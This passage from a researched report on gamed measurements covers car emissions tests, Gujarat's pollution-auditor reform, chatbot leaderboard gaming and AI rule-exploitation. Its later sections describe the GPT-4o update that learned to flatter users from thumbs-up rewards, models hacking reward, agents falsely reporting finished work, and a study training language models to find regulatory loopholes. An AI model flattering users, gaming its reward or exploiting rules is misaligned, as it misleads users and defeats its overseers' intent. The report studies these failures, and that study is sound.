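| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 18% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19% |

The size of the gap depends on whose driving the data cover. The logs come mainly from private cars, while company cars make up around 60% of new registrations and typically have a gap about eight percentage points larger. An earlier ICCT report put the gap at around 42%, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Such differences cannot explain the rise under the old test, which is much too large and appears within a single source.

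Reynaert and Sallee link that rise to policy. They used records of 66 million refuelling stops by more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands between 2004 and 2015. The gap between rated and actual fuel use was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. It then grew quickly, and 2014 models used over 50% more fuel on average than their ratings implied. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policies began was false. Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which may have raised the gap throughout but does not explain the timing of the jump. The pattern was similar for all manufacturers.

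Reynaert and Sallee conclude that car buyers gained on balance from this gaming. Without regulation, an exaggerated rating misleads some buyers into choosing the wrong car and lets the seller charge more for a car that looks economical. Under a strict emissions standard, however, gaming lowers prices. A manufacturer that complies honestly has to sell more of the small, efficient cars that many customers would rather not buy, while one that games the test avoids this cost and passes part of the saving on to buyers. In simulations of the European market, this benefit was about ten times the loss from badly informed choices, over a wide range of assumptions.

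The result depends on honest compliance being expensive. If manufacturers could cut fuel use cheaply, buyers would gain less from gaming. The result also excludes climate damage. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emissions cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming damage of $40 per ton of carbon dioxide. The cost therefore fell mainly on people who were neither buying nor selling the cars. Car buyers had little reason to complain about a test that kept prices down, just as investors had little reason to complain about a high rating that let them hold a risky bond.

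Competition also made it harder for manufacturers to stay honest. In the same simulations, the emissions standard roughly tripled the profit a single manufacturer could make by gaming while all the others stayed honest.

Europe began to replace its old laboratory test in September 2017 with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). The comparison for 2018 suggests that this removed most of the gap between official and on-road emissions. A car that emits 130 grams per kilometre on the road would have had an official figure of 100 under the old test and about 120 under the new one. This agrees with ICCT (2024), which divides new-test values by 1.21 to make them comparable with old-test ones. A more accurate figure makes fines and taxes based on it harder to escape, although it does not make the car cleaner.

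### Testing nitrogen oxides on the road

For nitrogen oxides, Europe went further and began testing cars on the road. ICCT (2014) had gathered data on 15 recent diesel cars from 97 trips totalling 6,400 kilometres. Their nitrogen oxide emissions averaged roughly 560 milligrams per kilometre, about seven times the European laboratory limit of 80 milligrams.

From September 2017, new models had to pass a *real driving emissions* test as well as the laboratory one. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic with a portable measuring system attached, and the measured emissions have to stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a tolerance factor. The factor was 2.1 at first, which allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre. It fell to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, for new models from January 2020 and for all new cars a year later.

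The tolerance partly reflects the lower precision of portable instruments, but the initial allowance of 2.1 times the stated limit also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. A diesel car emitting the 2014 average would still have had to cut its emissions by 70% to pass the first version, and by 80% to pass the second.

Diesel cars approved under the road test have generally emitted far less nitrogen oxide in ordinary driving than the diesel cars of 2014. The test probably caused much of this improvement, although lawsuits and the damage to Volkswagen's reputation also gave manufacturers reasons to improve. The road test supplied evidence that the laboratory test could not, as did the second measurements used to check pollution auditors in Gujarat.

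A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise than a laboratory test because traffic makes every trip different. Software that cleaned the exhaust only during tests would have to distinguish an official trip from a commute over similar roads. Manufacturers can still game the test because the rules limit it to certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, which leaves them less reason to control emissions outside those limits.

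### Plug-in hybrids

The carbon dioxide figure still comes from the laboratory test rather than the road test, and the gap between that figure and emissions on the road is now largest for plug-in hybrids. These cars have a battery that drivers can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs low. Their emissions depend heavily on how often drivers plug them in, which a laboratory test cannot measure, so regulators assume a share of driving that is electric, called the *utility factor*, based on the car's electric range.

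Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings and found that real emissions were 265% above the official value for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and 401% above it for those registered in 2023. *Smoke screen* (Navas Gohlke and Gimbert, 2025), from the campaign group Transport & Environment, similarly puts real emissions at 3.5 times the official figure in 2021 and 4.9 times in 2023, and attributes the gap mainly to the assumed share of electric driving. According to Particle.news' *Plug-In Hybrids Emit Nearly Five Times Official Levels, Major EU Study Finds*, the official method assumed that about 84% of driving was electric, while the meters suggested about 27%.

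Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre when running on its engine and none when running on its battery. If the official figure assumes that 84% of driving is electric, it is 150 × 0.16, or 24 grams. If the owner drives electrically 27% of the time, the car emits 150 × 0.73, or about 110 grams, which is 4.6 times as much. The true ratio can be higher because the engine also starts during some of the driving counted as electric.

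Small changes in the assumption have large effects when *u* is already high. If a bigger battery raises the assumed share from 84% to 90%, the official figure falls from 24 grams to 15. An owner who charges no more often than before still emits 110 grams, so the ratio rises from 4.6 to 7.3. Longer battery ranges may explain part of the growth in the gap. The sample may explain another part, since it covers only 16% of the hybrids registered in 2023 and may contain too many expensive models.

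Manufacturers benefit because European limits apply to the average emissions of the cars they sell. One such hybrid and one petrol car with an official figure of 150 grams have an official average of 87 grams, but they average about 130 on the road even if the petrol car matches its official figure. Owners similarly keep tax breaks based on official emissions whether or not they ever plug the car in. A company-car driver whose employer pays for petrol may have little reason to charge the battery.

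European regulators have started to correct the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electricity. The original formula compared a car's electric range with a fixed distance of 800 kilometres. The 2025 version raised that distance to 2,200 kilometres, and the version planned for 2027 would raise it to 4,260. For a car with an electric range of about 70 kilometres, the assumed share fell from 84% to roughly 54% under the 2025 version and would fall to roughly 34% under the 2027 version.

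| Formula | Assumed electric share | Official figure (g/km) | Emissions at 27% electric (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 24 | 110 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 54% | 69 | 110 | 1.6 |
| Planned for 2027 | 34% | 99 | 110 | 1.1 |

On these numbers, the planned correction would remove most of the remaining error, but it may not happen. A preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). In electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026), Peter Mock, who runs the ICCT in Europe, says that even the 2025 formula does not estimate road emissions accurately. Manufacturers say that drivers now cover more distance on electric power, but the data can't be used to test this because they only include cars registered up to 2023.

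Díaz and colleagues find that, across the whole market excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, average official emissions fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while real emissions fell by only 1%. The 1% figure is probably too low. It is based on drivers' logs for the earlier cars and on-board meters for the later ones, and the logs give a gap between official and real emissions that is five to seven points smaller. Correcting for this would make the real fall about 5 or 6%, around a third of the official one.

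On-board meters are a more general fix because they record a car's fuel use and distance over its lifetime, so there is no test schedule for its software to recognise. European law requires the Commission to assess a mechanism that would use this data to adjust each manufacturer's emissions performance from 2030 if the gap between laboratory and road figures grows. Díaz and colleagues argue that the mechanism could start in 2027. A manufacturer would then gain much less from a low laboratory figure that its cars did not match on the road.

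The meters also need to be checked, especially once money depends on their readings. Manufacturers have to demonstrate the meters' accuracy when a model is approved, but they also reported to the authorities all the readings published so far. National governments have been collecting readings at vehicle inspections since 2023, and publishing those would let outsiders compare them with the manufacturers' data.

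## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, paid the auditors who measured their pollution, just as companies pay the car test centres and bond raters that judge them. In 2009, researchers changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of the factories. The auditors became much more honest, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. This is unusually good evidence that a regulator can repair a corrupted measure by changing who picks, pays and checks the people doing the measuring. Gujarat later adopted most of the reform but left out the checks on auditors.

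### Factories that hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers sued the state government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring factories with high pollution potential to send a yearly report from a private auditor to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

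Strict rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile mill cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

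The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use and barely looked at them. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### The experiment

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile mills. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one.

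In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the audit, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. An independent repeat measurement of a sample of cases is called a *back-check*.

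In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. An auditor with ten factories would lose 175,000 rupees, or about $3,500, by falling from the top group to the bottom.

### Readings just below the limit

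The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, and that 73% were between three quarters of the limit and the full limit.

Such bunching could also occur without fraud, if factories spent just enough on filters to get under the limit or officials set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet. To test for fraud, the researchers also sent back-checkers to factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The back-checkers found 59% of these factories over the limit. The table gives the share of particle readings that fell in the narrow band just below the limit.

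| Who took the reading | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers | 19% | 14% |

Back-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to hide very low readings, so many were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything. Skipping the measurement saved money, and a reading just under the limit attracted no attention from the board.

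Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but back-checkers found only 56% within it. The 29-point gap may not hold exactly across all factories, because the researchers chose factories to back-check partly to include auditors who worked under both systems.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The reform cut the gap by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than back-checkers did.

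Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, as nine had in the first. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory in the reformed system. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. The gap between audit and back-check readings also narrowed within firms, but the change was not statistically significant. This second comparison is less conclusive because far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

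About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction came mainly from water pollution. Air pollution fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

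The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty factories in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. But Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to believe those readings, because the same factories had histories of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the factories that cleaned up had mostly been far above it. The board's penalties probably explain why the improvement came from those factories. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the power, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was below one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor. Anyone who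 judged the reform by the compliance rate alone would have missed most of its benefit.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive because the estimate of pollution's harm may not fit Gujarat and the cleanup cost includes only equipment.

### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment tested the changes as a package, because there were too few factories to test each one separately. The changes probably depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or share it with the factory. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win work. A randomly assigned auditor paid only the old market price could not afford to measure properly.

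Some evidence separately supports paying auditors by accuracy. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the ordinary group, at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point and had shown them how the formula scored their first-year readings, so the bonus may not explain the whole rise. Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the reform's success, because audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly only under the reformed one.

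Auditors could game the bonus formula because it averaged errors across nine pollutants, so positive and negative errors canceled out. An auditor could understate a pollutant that was over its limit and offset the error by overstating another that was safely below. One year may have been too short for auditors to discover this. Ignoring the sign of the errors would close the loophole, but ordinary changes in pollution between the two visits would then affect an auditor's score more.

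### Why extra inspections did less

The same researchers ran another experiment at the same time, in which the board doubled its own inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that this raised compliance only slightly.

When the board chose where to send inspectors, it visited half of the factories less than once a year and could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections the board targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Random inspections less often reached the extreme polluters, which were the ones the board was prepared to punish.

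Random checks work better on auditors than on factories. An auditor who knows that any reading may be rechecked has a reason to report every reading honestly, whereas an extra visit to a factory achieves little if the board won't act on what it finds. Honest audits could also help the board choose which factories to inspect, because it had poor information about which were dirtiest.

### What Gujarat kept

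The board's leadership approved the reform in 2012, but the reform needed the High Court's permission and could not start until January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a fixed fee. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by the organisation that funded the evaluation, found that the board had still not introduced back-checks in the field. Its officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects that the obstacle was money, staffing or the influence of existing auditors.

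The omission matters because random assignment stops auditors from competing for work by being lenient, but not from taking bribes or inventing readings. Desk officials are unlikely to notice a plausible invented reading.

In 2022 India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits the government, examined reports from the reformed scheme for 26 industrial sites. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. The chapter does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, so they could reflect carelessness as easily as fraud. The sites included power stations and refineries, which are very different from the small and medium-sized mills in the experiment.

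The audit reports were not public, so outsiders could not make such comparisons. The state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018. The number of pollution samples the board took per permit in force fell from about two in 2007–08 to less than one in 2019–20.

Other states were slow to adopt the scheme. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of it but kept rules that let factories certify their own compliance. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and if an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. They make an agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance but do not list back-checks among its duties. They also allow auditors to do audits that a company assigns to them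 directly, which could bring back the old conflict of interest.

The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing that agency at the end of December 2025. In June 2026 the environment minister described the audits as mandatory for industry and promoted them as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

### A market based on continuous monitors

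Gujarat has also tried measuring pollution without auditors' visits. In Surat, factories that burn solid fuel have installed devices that send live readings of their particle emissions to the board. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes another randomised experiment, which used these readings to run the world's first market for particle emissions.

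In such a market, the regulator caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap. Each factory must hold enough permits to cover its emissions. Suppose one factory can cut a tonne of emissions for $100 and another for $300. If the first cuts an extra tonne and sells its spare permit to the second for $200, each is $100 better off and total emissions stay the same.

The experiment covered 317 large coal-burning plants, according to The Week's *India's first pollution market cuts emissions* (2025). Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than those under the ordinary rules, and their compliance costs were 11% lower. Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time, Greenstone and colleagues report. ThePrint contrasts this with 66% compliance under the ordinary rules, but the two figures measure compliance with different obligations. Plants in the market have to hold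 permits for their total emissions, while plants under the ordinary rules have to keep the concentration of particles below a limit.

Better measurement cannot explain the difference in emissions, because the researchers drew both groups from factories that already had the monitors. The groups faced different consequences for polluting. Under the ordinary rules, a factory gained nothing by cutting emissions further below the limit and risked little by slightly exceeding it. In the market, every extra kilogram emitted used up a permit that the factory could otherwise have sold.

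That also gives factories more reason to tamper with the monitors, so the monitors need back-checks as much as the auditors did. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market's benefits would be at least 25 times its costs if it ran well at all 906 solid-fuel plants in Surat. Gujarat has been setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to SciDev.Net's *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*. Mongabay-India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that weak pollution boards could make the model hard to copy elsewhere.

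### Where the repair would work

Back-checks work only when a second person can measure the same thing soon afterwards. A factory's waste water is usually similar ten days later, but nobody can check the default risk on a seven-year bond that quickly. The American plan to assign credit raters centrally, which was not adopted, would therefore not have revealed which raters were careless. A regulator could still have back-checked some of the inputs, for example by verifying borrowers' incomes and house valuations for a random sample of mortgages.

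Random assignment is also harder to use where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, who have to learn a company's books, might need assignments that last several years. Longer assignments give the auditor and client more time to start colluding, which makes independent checks more important.

Duflo and colleagues observed the reform for only two years and warn that its effects might fade if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks had some protection against this, since they audited a different class of factory and did not compete for the same work. A permanent scheme could rotate the back-checkers and have the regulator repeat a few of their measurements.

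Honest auditors also can't report on factories that never submit an audit. About 30% of the factories in the experiment filed no report in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that some of these were especially dirty. The board could legally close a factory for failing to file, but unless it punishes a missing report at least as severely as a bad one, the worst polluters will do better by not filing.

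## Chatbot leaderboards and thumbs-up ratings

AI developers have been able to hide bad scores on the best-known public ranking of chatbots by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing a score for only one, much as factories in Gujarat could avoid a bad audit by not filing it. The ranking is based on users' votes, and developers can also train models on such votes. If a model learns from them to please voters without giving better answers, the developer has gamed the ranking and the model has hacked its reward in the same training run. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. OpenAI had trained it partly on a simpler signal, users' thumbs-up ratings.

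### From blind votes to a score

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and is now called Arena. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from affecting the vote, and since users write their own questions, a developer cannot just train a model on a fixed list of answers.

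A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that face strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength π and finds the strengths that best fit all the votes:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The published score is a logarithm of this strength on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

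According to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, small leads matter because the ranking "has emerged as the de facto public leaderboard" and affects funding, launches and publicity. The top place can change hands within days. Google took it on 14 November 2024, OpenAI on 20 November, and Google again a day later with a different model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) treats such quick returns as a sign that developers were testing several versions at once.

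### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result. They found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta launched its Llama 4 models. They also found ten from Google but none from academic labs. Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

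Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, as it does when a bond issuer shops among raters. If 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores follow a bell curve, the highest score is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. The amount of noise depends on the number of votes. The table assumes no ties and evenly matched opponents whose strength is already known.

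| Votes per version | Standard error (points) | Inflation, best of 2 | Inflation, best of 10 | Inflation, best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

To measure this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, but a developer who can choose between two such scores still gains by picking the higher one.

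Arena itself estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's figures. It added that the inflation disappears as new votes arrive. If a version is selected on 1,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, the average over all 3,000 retains a third of the original error, or about 7 points for the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues reported a much larger gain from a simulation, in which privately testing ten versions added around 100 points, although elsewhere they give around 50 points with twenty. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen, and this seems right. The simulation also let the versions differ in true strength, so part of the gain came from finding a version that voters really preferred.

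Cohere's second test was closer to what a developer would do. It entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference in quality. Arena sees no harm in real gains. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps developers serve millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

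Whether Arena is right depends on how well votes track the goal of useful, correct answers. New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that wins by being charming, because the new voters like charm too. For example, the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the version that Meta had actually released.

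Arena also replied to Singh and colleagues that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. This answer disappointed Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The rule still leaves room for selection, because a developer can see all the private scores before deciding which version to release.

### Training on the voters' questions

Contests also give developers new questions from real users. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question users ask the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has only the public data or must ask Arena for 20% of the data involving its model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena says that it shows the best models more often because users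 enjoy them more, and that the largest companies often have several of the best models.

Last month's questions are useful because many are asked again. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the Arena. They then had an AI judge compare each copy with one of Meta's models on 500 difficult Arena questions.

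| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Meta's model | Score on a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score did not improve. Arena replied that the 500 questions are a fixed test without human voters, so the result is not evidence about its leaderboard. Scores on the test correlate at 98.6% with the human ranking, but as Baker showed for bonuses, a high correlation among existing models is weak evidence about a model trained to do well on the test. Such training would probably also help with human voters, but this experiment cannot measure how much.

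It is also unclear how much of the gain was real improvement, because the exam is multiple choice and a model could get better at answering people's questions without learning more facts. Still, the experiment shows that a developer with access to the data could raise a model's place in this kind of ranking without making it better at everything.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models had only 47. The Bradley–Terry model can compare two chatbots that were never paired if both faced the same opponents under similar conditions. But users' questions changed over time, with more in Russian and more about mathematics and code. The score of a chatbot that was removed early is based on the older questions, which makes comparisons with newer chatbots less reliable.

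### What Arena changed

Arena first responded by promising to keep a public record of retired models and to label some scores "provisional". A score would get the label if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and would keep it until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules in force in October 2026, which go further in some ways. Any score from anonymous testing is now preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, however many versions the developer tried. A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released one differs, a rule that would have covered the Llama 4 entry.

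Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger rules, a fixed limit on private versions (for example, three at a time) and publication of every score. Arena adopted neither. Developers may still test several versions "subject to our system's constraints", receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test is complete.

The dispute did not hurt Arena commercially. In October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its valuation in January.

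### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

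Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall, 0.675 to 0.60, when users' ratings carry a quarter of the weight, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, when they carry half. Two changes that each move a quarter of the weight towards what users like would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would teach the model to flatter. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

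OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of those required for launch measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the new reward's weakness and was a poor check on it. If users reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in a trial.

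Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". The company launched it anyway because the numbers were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for flattery before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testers. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

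OpenAI considers thumbs ratings often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop using them. Its account was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much the ratings contributed compared with the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback more generally.

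A company can make the same mistake without training a model, by rewriting a chatbot's instructions until its ratings rise. tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026) describes hypothetical users who give a thumbs-down to a code reviewer for finding a real bug, and to a calendar assistant for correctly saying that there is no free slot before Friday. These examples suggest a partial remedy, which is to discard ratings that punish a correct answer. A company can do this for the calendar assistant by checking the calendar, but it has no such record to check when a user asks whether to leave a job.

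In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking based on reward models, which learn from millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. A reward model needs no new voters, so a developer with unrestricted access to one could test thousands of versions instead of 27. The developer would then be optimising much harder for voters' tastes, and for any errors the reward model made in predicting them.

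In October, Arena added an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or complete tasks deceptively. The index could catch failures that votes miss, since a user who believes a false report of finished work may well give it a thumbs-up.

### Correcting, hiding and limiting the scores

Arena has tried to separate style from substance. If voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that always writes the longer one gains about 70 rating points from length alone. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the original site, began to estimate such effects from the votes and subtract them. Its correction covers answer length, headings, bold type and lists.

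This makes an easy form of gaming less effective, but only for features that someone has thought to measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later developed a similar correction for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after newer models had become more expressive. Flattery is harder to correct for, because agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Correcting for length can also go too far, since extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

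*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses evaluators, such as the data company Scale AI, that hide some or all of their test questions, which keeps developers from training on them. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question during the test, so the questions may be secret only for the first test. Outsiders also can't check whether hidden questions are any good, though an evaluator could let them check later by publishing each set after replacing it. Hiding questions would not have helped OpenAI, because its problem was what users liked.

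Limiting private entries reduces the score inflation that comes from luck when a developer publishes only its best result. With 1,000 votes per version, a limit of three versions would cut the inflation to about 9 points, from 22 for the best of 27. Publishing every score would let readers correct for the inflation themselves. Neither rule would stop a developer from hiring its own panel of voters and tuning a model to please them before entering a single version.

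The last safeguard concerns funding. In September 2025 LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and promised that commercial interests would not affect the leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. TechCrunch's headline describes the leaderboard as "funded by the companies it ranks", which is more accurate for Arena's customers than for its shareholders. The investors named in its two 2026 funding rounds include no leading AI developer, though Google's data science platform Kaggle was among the project's early donors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

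The arrangement resembles issuer-pays credit ratings, but Arena has less freedom to favour a customer than a rating agency does, because the votes are blind and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data. It still decides how often to show each model, when to retire one and how many private versions to accept, and a customer might want favours on any of these. The unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues described came before the paid service, so it is not evidence that money has changed a ranking.

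An evaluator funded by a government or a charity would have no customers to please. It would still need permission from developers to test unreleased models, which would give them some influence over it. If it counted the same votes, it would also still rank a flattering model too highly.

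## AI agents as buyers, sellers and finders of loopholes

In most of the earlier cases, people worked out how to raise a proxy themselves, sometimes with the help of software. AI systems can now do more of that work. A model can search a set of rules for plans that comply with the wording but defeat the purpose, and a seller can train one on whatever persuades customers. Sellers may also learn to exploit predictable patterns in the choices of *shopping agents*, which choose and buy things on a person's behalf. But an agent that reads every listing could make advertising less powerful, and regulators can also use models to search for loopholes. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, so it shows what could happen more reliably than how often it happens in real markets and institutions.

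### Searching rules for gaps

A regulation is a proxy too, because lawmakers want some outcome and write down conditions that officials can check. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a language model to find gaps between the conditions and the intended outcome. The researchers built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations, in areas such as finance and healthcare, where people had found loopholes that the authorities later closed by amendment. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as an answer key. The other 40 are 20 invented systems with planted loopholes and a version of each rewritten as a story set in a fantasy world.

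The model in training receives the rules, the formula for scoring outcomes and a list of *patches*, which are amendments that block the tricks it has already found. It writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matches the plan to actions on a fixed menu, works out the consequences of those actions from written instructions and calculates a score. The model in training never receives the menu or those instructions.

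A plan that violates a patch gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets 1 if it beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the plans from the same round. After each round, the system turns every successful exploit into a new patch, so repeating an old exploit gets no reward.

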